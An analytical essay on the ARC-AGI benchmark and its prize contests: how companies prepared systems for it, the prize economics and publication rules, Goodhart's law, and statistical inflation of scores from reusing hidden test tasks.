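The best-documented case of a large company's staff building a system specifically for ARC-AGI comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Jean-François Puget, a researcher there, wrote a paper for the 2024 competition that won a $2,500 runner-up prize, and NVIDIA published it. Puget adapted a language model to two-dimensional grids. Such models normally read a grid as one long line of symbols, so two cells that touch vertically can end up far apart. A two-dimensional design keeps track of each cell's row and column, which makes shapes easier to recognise.

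Puget returned in 2025 with I. Sorokin under the name NVARC and won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with a score of 24.03%, earning $25,000. They generated many artificial puzzles for training and improved the test-time training system that had won the year before. They also added parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its answer.

This is tuning in the fullest sense, but NVIDIA as a company may not have put much into it. The organisers credit the winning entry's paper to two people and don't report how much working time or computing power NVIDIA gave them. Researchers often enter contests out of personal interest, with their employer's approval, and the prize money would hardly matter to a company of NVIDIA's size.

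### How far each lab went

| Company | Reported a score | Tuned a system for the test | Set its research agenda by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes, at the o3 launch | to some extent, for the o3 preview | suggested by one remark, then apparently denied |
| Google DeepMind | yes, according to ARC Prize | possibly | no evidence |
| Anthropic | yes, according to ARC Prize | no evidence | no evidence |
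| xAI | yes, according to ARC Prize | no evidence | no evidence |
| NVIDIA | yes, as a competitor | yes | no evidence |

Google DeepMind is marked "possibly" because Gemini 3's reasoning showed signs of ARC data, though the organisers couldn't tell whether this was accidental or intentional. The blanks for Anthropic and xAI are weak evidence that they did no tuning, because companies seldom publish what they train on. OpenAI's disclosure about o3 was unusual, and without it people might have assumed that the preview model had never been prepared for the test.

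Of the five labs, only OpenAI could plausibly have let ARC-AGI shape its research agenda, and its later conduct is evidence against that. OpenAI left the puzzles out of the released o3's direct training and sold a model that scored 23 points lower than the preview, which would be odd if the ARC-AGI score had been guiding its research. The preview looks more like a general reasoning model that OpenAI had lightly prepared for the test and then ran at great expense for a launch. OpenAI did stay interested in the test, and ARC Prize was still testing the company's models in 2026, when it ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses.

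OpenAI and NVIDIA are also the only labs from 2024 that could plausibly be the organisers' "multiple large corporate labs". Both had done some work on the puzzles by the end of that year, so the claim may be accurate if an "internal effort" can be as small as one researcher's paper or a few hundred tasks in a training mix. Rising scores aren't enough to establish whether any lab went further, because a lab working on reasoning in general would also expect to do better on ARC-AGI. Better evidence would be a team whose stated goal was to do well on the benchmark, or a record of experiments that a lab kept or dropped because of their ARC-AGI results.

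## What the prize pays, and what companies gain besides

OpenAI's expensive runs of o3 couldn't have won any prize money, because ARC Prize pays only for systems that run offline and whose code is public. OpenAI evidently wanted the score for other reasons. A startup can enter the contest and publish its code, so prize money might explain more of its interest, but the prizes are probably too small to explain much of it.

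### The 2024 rules and MindsAI's refusal

Chollet and colleagues list a 2024 grand prize of $600,000 for the first team to reach 85% on the private tasks, along with $50,000 for the top scores and $75,000 for papers. The grand prize had started at $500,000 and the paper prizes at $50,000. The organisers raised both in September. By then 921 teams had entered, and only 17 had beaten the 26% that anyone could get by submitting freely available code. In the post announcing the increase, ARC Prize (2024) described the grand prize as money for up to five teams that passed 85%, not just the first. No team came close to 85%, so the discrepancy had no effect, and the organisers paid about $125,000 in total.

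The rule that winners must publish their code was new. Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize with Chollet. He said in *The ARC Prize*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from the contest's first weeks, that entrants in the previous four years had not had to share their methods, so the organisers knew little about how the earlier systems worked.

MindsAI had the top score in 2024, 55.5%, but gave up first place by not publishing. First place paid $25,000, according to the winners' announcement by ARC Prize (2024). The choice suggests that the team valued secrecy at more than $25,000 plus the publicity of an official win. But $25,000 is only about a month's pay for one AI researcher, so the refusal would make sense whether the team thought its method was worth $50,000 or $50 million. It also doesn't show what MindsAI would have done if it had scored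 85% and stood to win $600,000.

Secrecy also gave MindsAI only limited protection, because the idea of test-time training was already public. Chollet and colleagues write that MindsAI's example inspired many teams to build their own versions. The ARChitects then published one that worked almost as well as MindsAI's.

A year later MindsAI, by then part of Tufa Labs, published its code and a paper, which ARC Prize links to among the 2025 winners. Third place paid the team $5,000, a fifth of what it had turned down the year before to keep its code private. The size of the prize doesn't seem to have decided whether the team published. Perhaps the method was worth less once others had published theirs, or perhaps Tufa wanted something from the contest that MindsAI hadn't, such as a reputation.

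Chollet and colleagues conceded that "progress prizes would not be sufficient to incentivize sharing for venture-funded startups". They were referring only to the smaller prizes, and to whether startups would publish their work rather than whether they would take part. A startup could still work on the puzzles and report a score while keeping its code private.

### What the money could justify

Here is an illustrative example with invented costs and odds. A startup assigns five researchers to ARC-AGI for six months. At $300,000 per researcher per year, including computing and overheads, this costs $750,000. If the team has a 5% chance of winning the $600,000 grand prize, the prize is worth $30,000 to it on average, or 4% of the cost. Suppose that only winning pays, and let *V* be everything else a win would bring. The project breaks even when

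0.05 × ($600,000 + V) = $750,000

which gives V = $14.4 million. The answer depends heavily on the odds. With a 20% chance of winning, *V* falls to about $3.2 million.

It is probably too strict to assume that only winning pays, because a record score can attract attention even if it falls short of 85%, as MindsAI's did. If the startup had a 40% chance of setting some kind of record, and any record paid off equally well, a record would need to bring in only $1.8 million to cover the remaining $720,000. The researchers may also learn things that the company can use elsewhere, in which case it shouldn't count the whole $750,000 as a cost of the contest.

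Economists call a contest like this an inducement prize. The sponsor pays only for success and doesn't need to know in advance who is likely to succeed, while the entrants bear the cost of failure. A standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, gives an idea of how much they should be willing to spend. Each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total spending. If the prize is *P*, an entrant who spends *x* against rivals who spend *Y* in total expects to gain

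P × x / (x + Y) − x

An extra dollar stops being worthwhile when P × Y / (x + Y)² = 1. If there are *n* identical entrants, *Y* is (n − 1)x, and each spends

x = P × (n − 1) / n²

For seven startups and a prize of $600,000, that comes to about $73,000 each, or three months of one researcher's time at the rate above. Together they would spend $514,000, less than the prize. The model assumes that somebody is certain to win. In 2024 probably nobody would, so the money alone justified spending even less. If each of the seven startups the organisers counted had one person working on ARC-AGI for a year, each would have spent about four times the model's figure, and would presumably have expected some other benefit.

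Entrants in other contests have spent far more than the model predicts. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for the first privately built craft to carry a person to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen put about $25 million into the craft that won in 2004, and the organisers estimated that the 26 teams together spent more than $100 million, ten times the prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations, with smaller yearly prizes for progress. The researchers who won the first yearly prize, worth $50,000, reported more than 2,000 hours of work, which comes to at most $25 an hour, and the other entrants received nothing.

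Both contests are famous because they attracted so much effort, so they may be poor guides to the typical prize. But they show that a prize can attract investment worth several times its value when entrants also want prestige, a future business or the pleasure of solving the problem. Allen's team licensed its technology to Virgin for space tourism, and several of the Netflix winners worked at AT&T's research laboratory, which paid their salaries throughout.

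The day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) answered critics who thought $1 million was tiny compared with the value of AGI. It wrote that the prize was meant to make people aware of the problem so that more researchers would try new ideas, and that a small sum could have a large effect on this. Knoop gave this as a reason for putting $1 million of his own money into the pool. The organisers paid out $125,000 in 2024, which works out at about $87 for each of the 1,430 teams.

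### A high score as a signal

Raising money on better terms, hiring people who would otherwise go to a larger lab, or persuading a first customer to try its product could be worth millions to a startup. All of these depend on convincing outsiders that the team is good, which is hard for a young company with no sales.

The economist Michael Spence described this kind of problem in 1973, using job applicants. Employers can't observe ability directly, but they can see a degree. If able people find the degree easier to get, it can identify them even if it taught them nothing useful. For this to work, the reward must be worth the effort and expense for able people but not for everyone else. The degree doesn't distinguish able people if the reward is too small for anyone to bother, or if the degree is so easy to get that everyone has one.

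A score on hidden ARC-AGI tasks fits this description quite well. The run can be cheap, but a weak team can't buy the answers, and an outside body checks the result. Scores on public tasks are a worse signal because teams can overfit to them. The signal also weakens once a record-setting team publishes its code. Anyone can then download it and get a similar score, so the same score is much weaker evidence about the next startup to report it.

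ARC Prize gives startup fundraising and product launches as reasons organisations announce scores. Poetiq is a useful test case because it set a verified record and announced a large investment soon afterwards.

Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer, both former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Poetiq in June 2025. Its software works with other companies' language models. A customer supplies a problem and a few hundred examples, and the software builds a specialised agent for that problem. In early December 2025, when Poetiq had six people, ARC Prize verified its score of 54% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, a record at the time. At $31 per task, a run over all 120 tasks would have cost about $3,700.

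Eight weeks later, on January 29, 2026, Poetiq (2026) announced that it had raised $45.8 million in seed funding, normally a startup's first substantial investment. The press release names no customers, but it mentions the ARC-AGI-2 record in its subheading and first paragraph. It also quotes Philipp Stauffer of FYRFLY Venture Partners, which co-led the round, saying it was remarkable that Poetiq had topped the benchmark within six months of launching.

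Another investor, Operator Collective, published its reasons in Brannan's *Poetiq*, which opens with the benchmark result and the excitement it caused online. But when Brannan explains why the firm invested, the founders' careers come first (21 years at Google for Baluja and more than ten for Fischer), followed by the record. Brannan also praises Poetiq's ability to work with any model supplier without having to compete with them.

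This fits the signalling account, but it doesn't establish that the score brought in the money. Neither Poetiq nor Brannan says when the investors committed. Negotiating a round can take months, so some investors may have agreed before December, and the company may have waited for a good moment to announce the round. Founders with these careers could probably have raised a large sum without a benchmark result. Startups that did well on ARC-AGI and then failed to find investors are also much less likely to issue press releases.

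The score wouldn't have needed to make much difference, though. Suppose, again for illustration, that the investors received 20% of the company for their $45.8 million. Poetiq would then be worth $229 million, and the $14.4 million from the break-even example would be about 6% of that. If a record made investors value the company 6% more highly, it would have paid for a project with a one-in-twenty chance of success. (The $45.8 million itself isn't a gain of that size, since the investors received shares in return.)

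Unlike MindsAI, which kept its method secret, Poetiq published the solver that ARC Prize verified. MindsAI's valuable asset was its method for solving the puzzles, and publishing would have given it away. Poetiq wants to sell the software that builds solvers, so it could publish one solver as an advertisement without revealing that software. This may be why the publication rule deters some companies and hardly troubles others.

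The later publicity also shows how easily outsiders lose track of which scores are good evidence. After OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Poetiq used it to score 75% on the public evaluation tasks. Poetiq's press release notes in brackets that these tasks were public. Brannan leaves this out, reporting the 75% right after the verified result and calling it an improvement of 16 percentage points on the previous leader. SiliconANGLE's *Poetiq nabs $45.8M in seed funding for its LLM-enhancing ‘meta-system’* (2026) gives the improvement as 16% and also doesn't mention that the tasks were public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, promoted the 75% result on social media, which was good publicity for Poetiq and for OpenAI's new model. If readers treat public and hidden scores alike, companies have less reason to seek testing on the harder, hidden tasks.

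Established companies have less need to prove themselves, but a score can still help them sell something. NVIDIA published an article about its employees' winning 2025 entry on its website for developers, who choose which chips and software to build on. The article, which is ordinary marketing, describes ARC-AGI as one of the most closely watched indicators of progress towards general reasoning.

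### New rules and the 2026 payouts

For 2025, the organisers raised the grand prize to $700,000 but left the total for leading scores at $50,000. They also tightened the publication rule. According to the *ARC Prize 2025* competition page, teams now had to release their code before they received an official score on the private tasks, so they had to decide whether to publish before they knew whether they had won. In 2024 a team could learn that it had the best private score, get the publicity and then decline to publish, as MindsAI did.

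This probably made the contest less attractive to secretive companies. Giotto.ai, which leads the list of *ARC Prize 2025* high scores, isn't among the prizewinners. It may have refused to publish, though it may instead have done poorly on the private tasks or broken some other rule. ARC Prize Verified, which the organisers launched the day after the 2025 contest closed, perhaps suited startups better, since it gave them a certified score to show investors without their having to enter the contest.

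For 2026 the organisers moved money from the distant target to prizes that somebody was likely to win. ARC Prize's early draft of the rules promised $425,000 to the top ARC-AGI-2 entry even if it scored below 85%, because this would be the last official contest on that version. The final page, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, divides $700,000 into $275,000 of progress prizes, a $275,000 grand prize and a $150,000 bonus. The progress prizes were more than five times those of the year before. The organisers also added prizes halfway through the ARC-AGI-3 contest for teams willing to publish early, with $37,500 in the first round.

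| Contest | Grand prize | Result | Paid out that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $600,000 | unclaimed | about $125,000 |
| 2025 | $700,000 | unclaimed | $137,500 |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | $275,000 | Yi-Chia Chen won it | nearly $1 million across all tracks |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | $700,000 | unclaimed | see above |

Faisal reports that Chen received about $450,000 of the 2026 money for the top ARC-AGI-2 score and for papers. Four teams passed 85% and shared the $150,000 bonus. At the rate in the earlier example, $450,000 would pay one researcher for a year and a half, but the five-person team for less than four months. Even after the redesign, the prizes were a much better deal for someone working alone than for a company. Tufa still entered both contests, so it presumably had reasons besides the money.

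### The case for making winners publish

ARC Prize insists on publication, even if this deters some of the strongest entrants, for reasons it gave in its launch announcement. ARC Prize (2024) argued that progress towards AGI had stalled and needed new ideas, while the largest labs had stopped sharing theirs. It pointed out that OpenAI had left all technical details out of its technical report on GPT-4, giving competition as the first reason. It contrasted this with the history of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in which each group could build on the published work of the one before. Researchers at Google published a method for machine translation in 2014. A group that included researchers at a German university then improved it with a technique called attention, a second Google team built the transformer around attention in 2017, and OpenAI used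 that design for its GPT models.

Knoop expected the contest to work in the same way. He told The Cognitive Revolution that beating the benchmark would take several years, and that at the end of each year everyone would start again from the best published code. This happened to a fair extent. For example, NVARC built its winning 2025 entry on the ARChitects' published system.

Publishing the details may matter more now than it did in 2024, when the idea of test-time training was enough for other teams to build their own versions. Frieder attributes the success of a top-ranked 2026 system to many complementary choices rather than any single component. The work included shrinking a 176-billion-parameter model to run on the contest's hardware, changing the serving software to reduce memory use, and recording the model's attempts for further training. A rival who knew only that the system used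 several coding agents would still have most of the work to do.

The launch argument was less convincing in its claims that one lab was highly unlikely to discover AGI alone and that the shift to secrecy was slowing progress. Six months after the launch, a closed lab, OpenAI, produced the largest jump in the benchmark's history. By December 2025 ARC Prize was comparing such reasoning systems in importance to the invention of language models. Secrecy evidently hadn't prevented new ideas, although it kept outsiders from studying them.

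The rule is also one-sided because it applies only to people who enter for prizes. OpenAI or Google can read all the winning code and publish nothing. A venture-funded startup that publishes may therefore be helping much larger competitors, which is a respectable reason to refuse. The organisers accept this because they want a solution that everyone can use. In 2024 they promised to keep the prize open if someone beat the benchmark privately. By December 2026 they had what they wanted for ARC-AGI-2, with several published systems scoring above 85% offline.

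### The organisers' money and their company

During 2025 individual donors, including the economist Tyler Cowen and the software entrepreneurs Dharmesh Shah and Aaron Levie, joined Chollet and Knoop in funding ARC Prize, and the five AI labs followed. ARC Prize announced the labs' donations without giving the amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much the foundation depends on them.

The founders wanted attention in 2024, though not short-term profit, since they were giving money away. They pursued it methodically. The investor Daniel Gross advised them to treat the prize like a startup, and they spent hundreds of hours on the website. The day after the launch, they reported 675,000 views on social media and said that over 4% of the site's visitors had signed up. Now that the foundation relies on donors, attention also helps to pay for its work. The foundation has rules against favouring donors,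 but it and its donors still share an interest in keeping the benchmark prominent, since a lab's high score is worth more if people think the test matters.

Chollet and Knoop launched both ARC Prize and a company, Ndea, as Knoop mentions in the 2025 results post. Ndea, announced in January 2025, is an AI lab that works on program synthesis guided by deep learning, in which a neural network helps search for a program that solves a problem. In a technical report from the same month, Chollet, Knoop and their co-authors predict that an untried version of this approach would do well on ARC-AGI. The founders therefore run a test and own a company that develops the kind of method they have publicly said should beat it. If investors and recruits accept the claim that ARC-AGI shows what current AI lacks, Ndea becomes more attractive to them. Like any other company, Ndea can also study every winning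 entry for free.

So far there is little sign that this has biased the contest. Ndea isn't among the 2024 or 2025 winners. The winning systems in both years relied on test-time training of language models, and the organisers publicised them widely.

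## Why attention might spoil a test: the theory

A high ARC-AGI score can bring a company investors or publicity whether the score comes from better reasoning or from better preparation for the puzzles. Economists and social scientists have long studied what happens to a measure when people have something to gain from it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1970 Charles Goodhart and other economists at the Bank of England found that the amount of money in Britain had a stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank took this as a reason to stop limiting bank lending directly and rely on interest rates instead. After it lifted the limits in 1971, banks competed much harder for deposits, the money supply grew rapidly and the relationship broke down. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the measure of money that failed worst was almost always the one the central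 bank had chosen to guide its policy.

Goodhart proposed his law in 1975, partly as a joke. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is a stronger claim, because Goodhart described only a tendency.

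The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law, arguably earlier. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was meant to monitor. One of his examples is a school programme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions that would be on the final test. Most people found this scandalous, but Campbell noted that they disagreed about whether tutors could use similar questions from other tests. Training models on ARC-like puzzles raises much the same issue.

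A measure can also be spoiled without harming the goal it stands for. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it sets the goal back. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such gaps are common enough, the highest scores will tend to come from cases that have them. The weak form would be enough to make ARC-AGI scores uninformative. The strong form would apply only if work on the puzzles held back general reasoning, perhaps by drawing researchers away from better ideas.

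### Four ways a score can drift from ability

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together. In regressional Goodhart, nobody has to do anything wrong. A score *M* is the sum of true ability *G* and some error, so anyone who picks the highest *M* is selecting partly for ability and partly for luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that entrants' true scores average 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that luck has a standard deviation of 5 points too. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true score of an entrant who got 55% is

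40 + (55 − 40) × 5² / (5² + 5²) = 47.5%

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as apparently the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Testing the winner on new puzzles would also remove the effect of luck. But some systems may be unusually good at coloured grids and ordinary at everything else, and more grid puzzles wouldn't reveal that.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional form is far from what the original law was about. The objection is fair, since the regressional effect would occur even if nobody cared about the prize. Attention still makes the effect worse, because the top score among a thousand entries is likely to owe more to luck than the top score among ten.

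Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones. In 2024 Chollet and colleagues estimated that a system like Ryan Greenblatt's, which had GPT-4o write thousands of programs per puzzle, could reach 85% by trying about 100 million per puzzle. Doing this for 100 puzzles would cost millions of dollars. A higher score is decent evidence of better reasoning among systems that try a similar number of programs, but a score reached by trying 100 million per puzzle may mostly reflect the budget.

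In causal Goodhart, the people who rely on a measure intervene in a way that breaks its link with the goal. A lab might track ARC-AGI scores internally to see whether its reasoning research is working. If someone then adds thousands of grid puzzles to the training data, the score can rise for reasons unrelated to that research. The lab can then no longer use the score to judge the research, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone.

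Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect in this category, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. British officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. ARC Prize wants general reasoning but pays for scores, so entrants have reason to raise their scores in any way the rules allow. As its *ARC-AGI-3* report explains, the ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated the problem by releasing a program that replays human players' moves to score 100% on all the public games in the benchmark's third version.

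The same critic finds the category "adversarial" too broad to be very useful. For ARC-AGI, it does group deception with ordinary practice, such as training openly on public puzzles, which the organisers invited developers to do.

### Ten thousand scores from 100 tasks

Entrants received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks in ARC-AGI-1, and statistical theory gives some idea of how much this reuse could have inflated those scores.

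A system's true score is the share of tasks it would solve if tested on every task the designers might have written in the same way. If the true score is *p* and the test has *n* tasks, one measured score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true score of 55% and 100 tasks, that is about 5 points, so the 2-point gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects in 2024 could easily have been luck.

With many entries, some will be luckier than that. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound for *k* entries that competitors have fixed in advance. The probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

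2k × e^(−2ε²n)

Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With k = 10,000, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.25, so there is at least a 95% chance that all 10,000 scores are within about 25 points of their true values. The same formula gives 14 points for a single entry, so the margin grows slowly with the number of scores. The estimate of 10,000 scores is rough, but tripling it would add only about one point. Four times as many tasks would halve the margin.

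An error of 25 points is close to a worst case for entries fixed in advance. The formula adds up the entries' chances of error as if each went wrong separately, but many real entries share code and succeed or fail on the same tasks. It also covers the largest error among all 10,000 entries, which may belong to a system nobody would have noticed.

In a real contest, though, teams look at a score, keep the changes that seemed to help and try again, rather than fixing all their entries in advance. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) explain that the amount of data analysts need grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions if they fix those questions beforehand, but can grow in proportion to the number of questions if they choose each one after seeing earlier answers.

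An entrant can find every answer to a hidden test of 100 yes-or-no questions in 101 entries, without learning anything about the subject. The entrant first answers "yes" to everything, then changes one answer at a time. Each change raises or lowers the score by one point, which reveals the correct answer.

Blum and Hardt describe a less obvious method, in which a competitor submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score above half, and takes their majority vote on each question. With k submissions and n questions, the inflation in the score grows roughly as √(k/n), much faster than when the entries are fixed in advance. They simulated this with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The combined answers scored well above chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000. An honest team that combines its best-scoring entries is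 doing something similar.

ARC-AGI is much harder to exploit in this way because an entrant has to guess a whole grid. A 10-by-10 grid can be filled with ten colours in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, so blind guesses will practically never be right and the entrant will learn nothing from the score. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in the worst case, the number of entries needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. They also used a good existing model to attack ImageNet, a photo-recognition test with 50,000 test images and 1,000 labels. Their best attack inflated the score by only about 3% after 5,000 tries.

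That result is less reassuring for ARC-AGI-1, because the ImageNet attack had one try for every ten images, while ARC-AGI-1 entrants had about 100 scores for every task. The number of plausible answers also matters, as Feldman and colleagues point out, and a good system may narrow a puzzle down to a few. Suppose a system can't solve 45 tasks but has a shortlist of four grids for each, one of them correct. The contest allows two attempts per task, so the entrant submits two of the four grids for every task, then switches to the other two on one task at a time. After 46 entries, the entrant knows which pair contains the right grid for each task and can solve all 45.

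Teams are unlikely to do this by accident, and the attack would be visible in the code that winners have to publish. Teams are more likely to gradually adopt changes that happen to suit the 100 tasks. Evidence from other Kaggle contests is mixed. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that final results there frequently show significant overfitting to the reused test set. But Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a photo-quality contest with 1,785 scored entries and 3,600 photos on the public leaderboard. They suggest that people overfit little if they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one.

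Their proposed leaderboard, the Ladder, enforces this habit by releasing a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a related safeguard. If a system does about as well on the hidden data as on its training data, the analyst learns only that the two results are close. Such methods need large test sets, and by Blum and Hardt's formula the Ladder guarantees nothing useful with 100 tasks. Chollet and colleagues chose a simpler remedy for later contests, with more tasks and separate sets for the running leaderboard and the final result.

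Reuse probably added much less than 25 points to the leading scores on ARC-AGI-1. The ARChitects' system did slightly better on the semi-private tasks, which the organisers introduced only in 2024, than on the much-used private ones.

### The argument from novelty

New hidden tasks deal with reuse, but developers can still practise on similar puzzles. The organisers originally thought that this wouldn't help. Chollet and colleagues described the benchmark's defining feature as tasks that nobody could get ready for beforehand, and the *ARC-AGI-3* report gives the reasoning behind the earlier versions. It amounts to this:

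- every task follows its own logic, so memorising the answer to one is no use on another;
- each task has only a few examples, too few for a system to find the rule by statistical pattern-matching;
- developers never see the hidden tasks, so they can't build in the answers;
- therefore preparation can't help, and a system that scores well must be working out new rules for itself.

If the argument were sound, the only way to raise an ARC-AGI score would be to build a system that reasons better. Goodhart's law would then hardly matter, however hard people aimed at the score.

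The claim that nobody can prepare for ARC-AGI is weakest on novelty, because two tasks can have different answers and rules and still draw on the same ideas. People get better at crosswords with practice for a similar reason, since setters reuse the same tricks. Chollet and colleagues themselves reported that the best test-time training systems of 2024 relied heavily on extra ARC-like puzzles, which suggests that preparation helps. A few examples aren't enough to learn a rule from scratch, but a trained system can draw on what it has already learned. The private tasks have probably stayed fairly secret, because contest entries run on them without internet access, although the Foundation does give the private ARC-AGI-3 games to a few partners.

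By 2026 the organisers had accepted this objection. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer could prepare for the test. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process. Because the checking is automatic, the model can practise on millions of puzzles. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, most will be close to something it has practised, leaving it little to work out during the test. The organisers believe that this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it, and cite signs of ARC data in a Gemini model's reasoning.

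If, for example, designers drew on 200 basic rules and combined two in each task, there would be 19,900 possible pairs, and a million generated puzzles would cover each pair about 50 times. If they combined four rules, there would be about 65 million combinations, and a million puzzles would cover less than 2% of them. This suggests that ARC-AGI-2, which combines rules, should be harder to cover with generated puzzles than ARC-AGI-1.

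A model might also do well on the four-rule tasks because it had learned from practice how to combine rules in general. That would be real progress, at least within grid puzzles, but the score alone can't distinguish it from dense coverage. By Chollet's 2019 definition, even this model would be less intelligent than one that reached the same skill, and so the same score, after a hundred puzzles.

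The Foundation concluded that designers need to make hidden tasks unlike anything they publish. ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for every private one, whereas most of the ARC-AGI-3 games are hidden. The designers also tested whether games differed enough from each other. If one program could solve two games and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games probably had too much in common.

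These measures help against developers who copy the public games, but less against a developer who generates a far wider variety of games and happens to cover the hidden ones. The Foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect the training data of a company's model.

### How attention can improve a test

Attempts to beat ARC-AGI exposed many of its flaws. The best single entry in 2020 scored only 20%, so the organisers had to pool all the entries to learn how vulnerable the puzzles were to brute-force search.

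Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its designers invited attacks on it, which they hadn't done with the earlier versions. They held a trial contest in 2025 and also had outside teams, including one at Duke University, look for weaknesses. Entries that used brute-force exploration took the top two places in the contest. For the finished games, the designers aimed to keep a player choosing actions at random from winning a level more than once in 10,000 tries, although they tolerated lucky wins on the easy opening levels.

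Attention also helps to pay for replacements. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of a benchmark, using the old one only for development. New tests are expensive. The Foundation tried out 414 candidate games on 486 people and paid each person at least $115 per session, so attendance fees alone came to roughly $56,000 or more. It also employed a team of game developers. Raising that much money would be hard for a benchmark that nobody cared about. But each replacement makes progress harder to track, because scores on a new version can't be compared directly with scores on the old one.

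Chollet and colleagues made another argument for attention after the 2024 contest. ARC-AGI had remained unsolved through five months of intense scrutiny with a $600,000 grand prize on offer, which they called "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". The logic is good, because a contest's failure is stronger evidence when the contest was more likely to find a solution. Suppose someone puts the chance that a workable method exists at 50%. If a small contest would find an existing method 10% of the time, its failure should lower that estimate only to 47%. If a large contest would find it 80% of the time, its failure should lower the estimate to 17%.

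But the contest tested only methods that could run within 12 hours on one graphics processor, using about $10 of computing per entry. It closed on November 10, and less than six weeks later OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 87.5% on the semi-private tasks. The lack of a winner had been poor evidence of what a company with far more computing power could do.

When thousands of people have tried everything the rules allow, failure is convincing but a high score is harder to interpret. The score could come from better reasoning, practice on similar puzzles, or both. To find out which, researchers have to test the same systems on tasks they couldn't have practised for.

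## Comparing scores on seen and unseen tasks

A system that has learned to reason should do about as well on hidden tasks as on public ones if the two sets are equally hard. Researchers have had trouble with this condition in nearly every comparison they have made.

### Public and semi-private scores in 2024

Chollet and colleagues published two scores for each system on the 2024 leaderboard that allowed internet access, one on the public evaluation tasks and one on the semi-private tasks. They considered a result overfit if the two scores differed by more than 10 percentage points.

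| System | Public (400 tasks) | Semi-private (100 tasks) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and co-authors | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

The test-time training system by Ekin Akyürek and co-authors is the only exception. The organisers still gave their paper second place in that year's paper prizes, which didn't depend on scores.

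The 10-point limit is rough. When both scores are near 50%, the gap between them has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so a system equally good at both sets would exceed the limit by chance about 7% of the time. If the public tasks were five points easier, it would exceed the limit about 20% of the time. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 15.3 points, but chance and easier public tasks together could.

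The organisers warned that the sets probably differ in difficulty. Given the same simple prompt, all four commercial models did somewhat better on the public tasks, which seems to support this. But those tasks had been online since 2019, so the models could have seen them in training, and the comparison can't separate that effect from a difference in difficulty.

The rule also misses practice on similar puzzles. If a developer trains a system on a huge number of ARC-style puzzles, the system's public and hidden scores should rise together and the gap should stay small. The o3 preview had gaps of only 7 and 4 points at its two levels of computing power, although OpenAI had trained it on 300 of the public training tasks. A small gap is decent evidence that a system hasn't memorised the public evaluation tasks, but hardly any evidence about how much it has practised.

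### Brute force on the private tasks

Keeping tasks hidden also doesn't guarantee that they require reasoning. The 2020 entries together solved 49 of the 100 private tasks by brute-force search, although no single entry scored above 20%.

The 49% is a ceiling for the pooled entries. A real system gets only a few attempts per task and would have to guess which team's answer to submit. Still, a single program by Agnis Liukis, who competed as alijs, later came fairly close, reaching 40% with this approach and taking third place in 2024.

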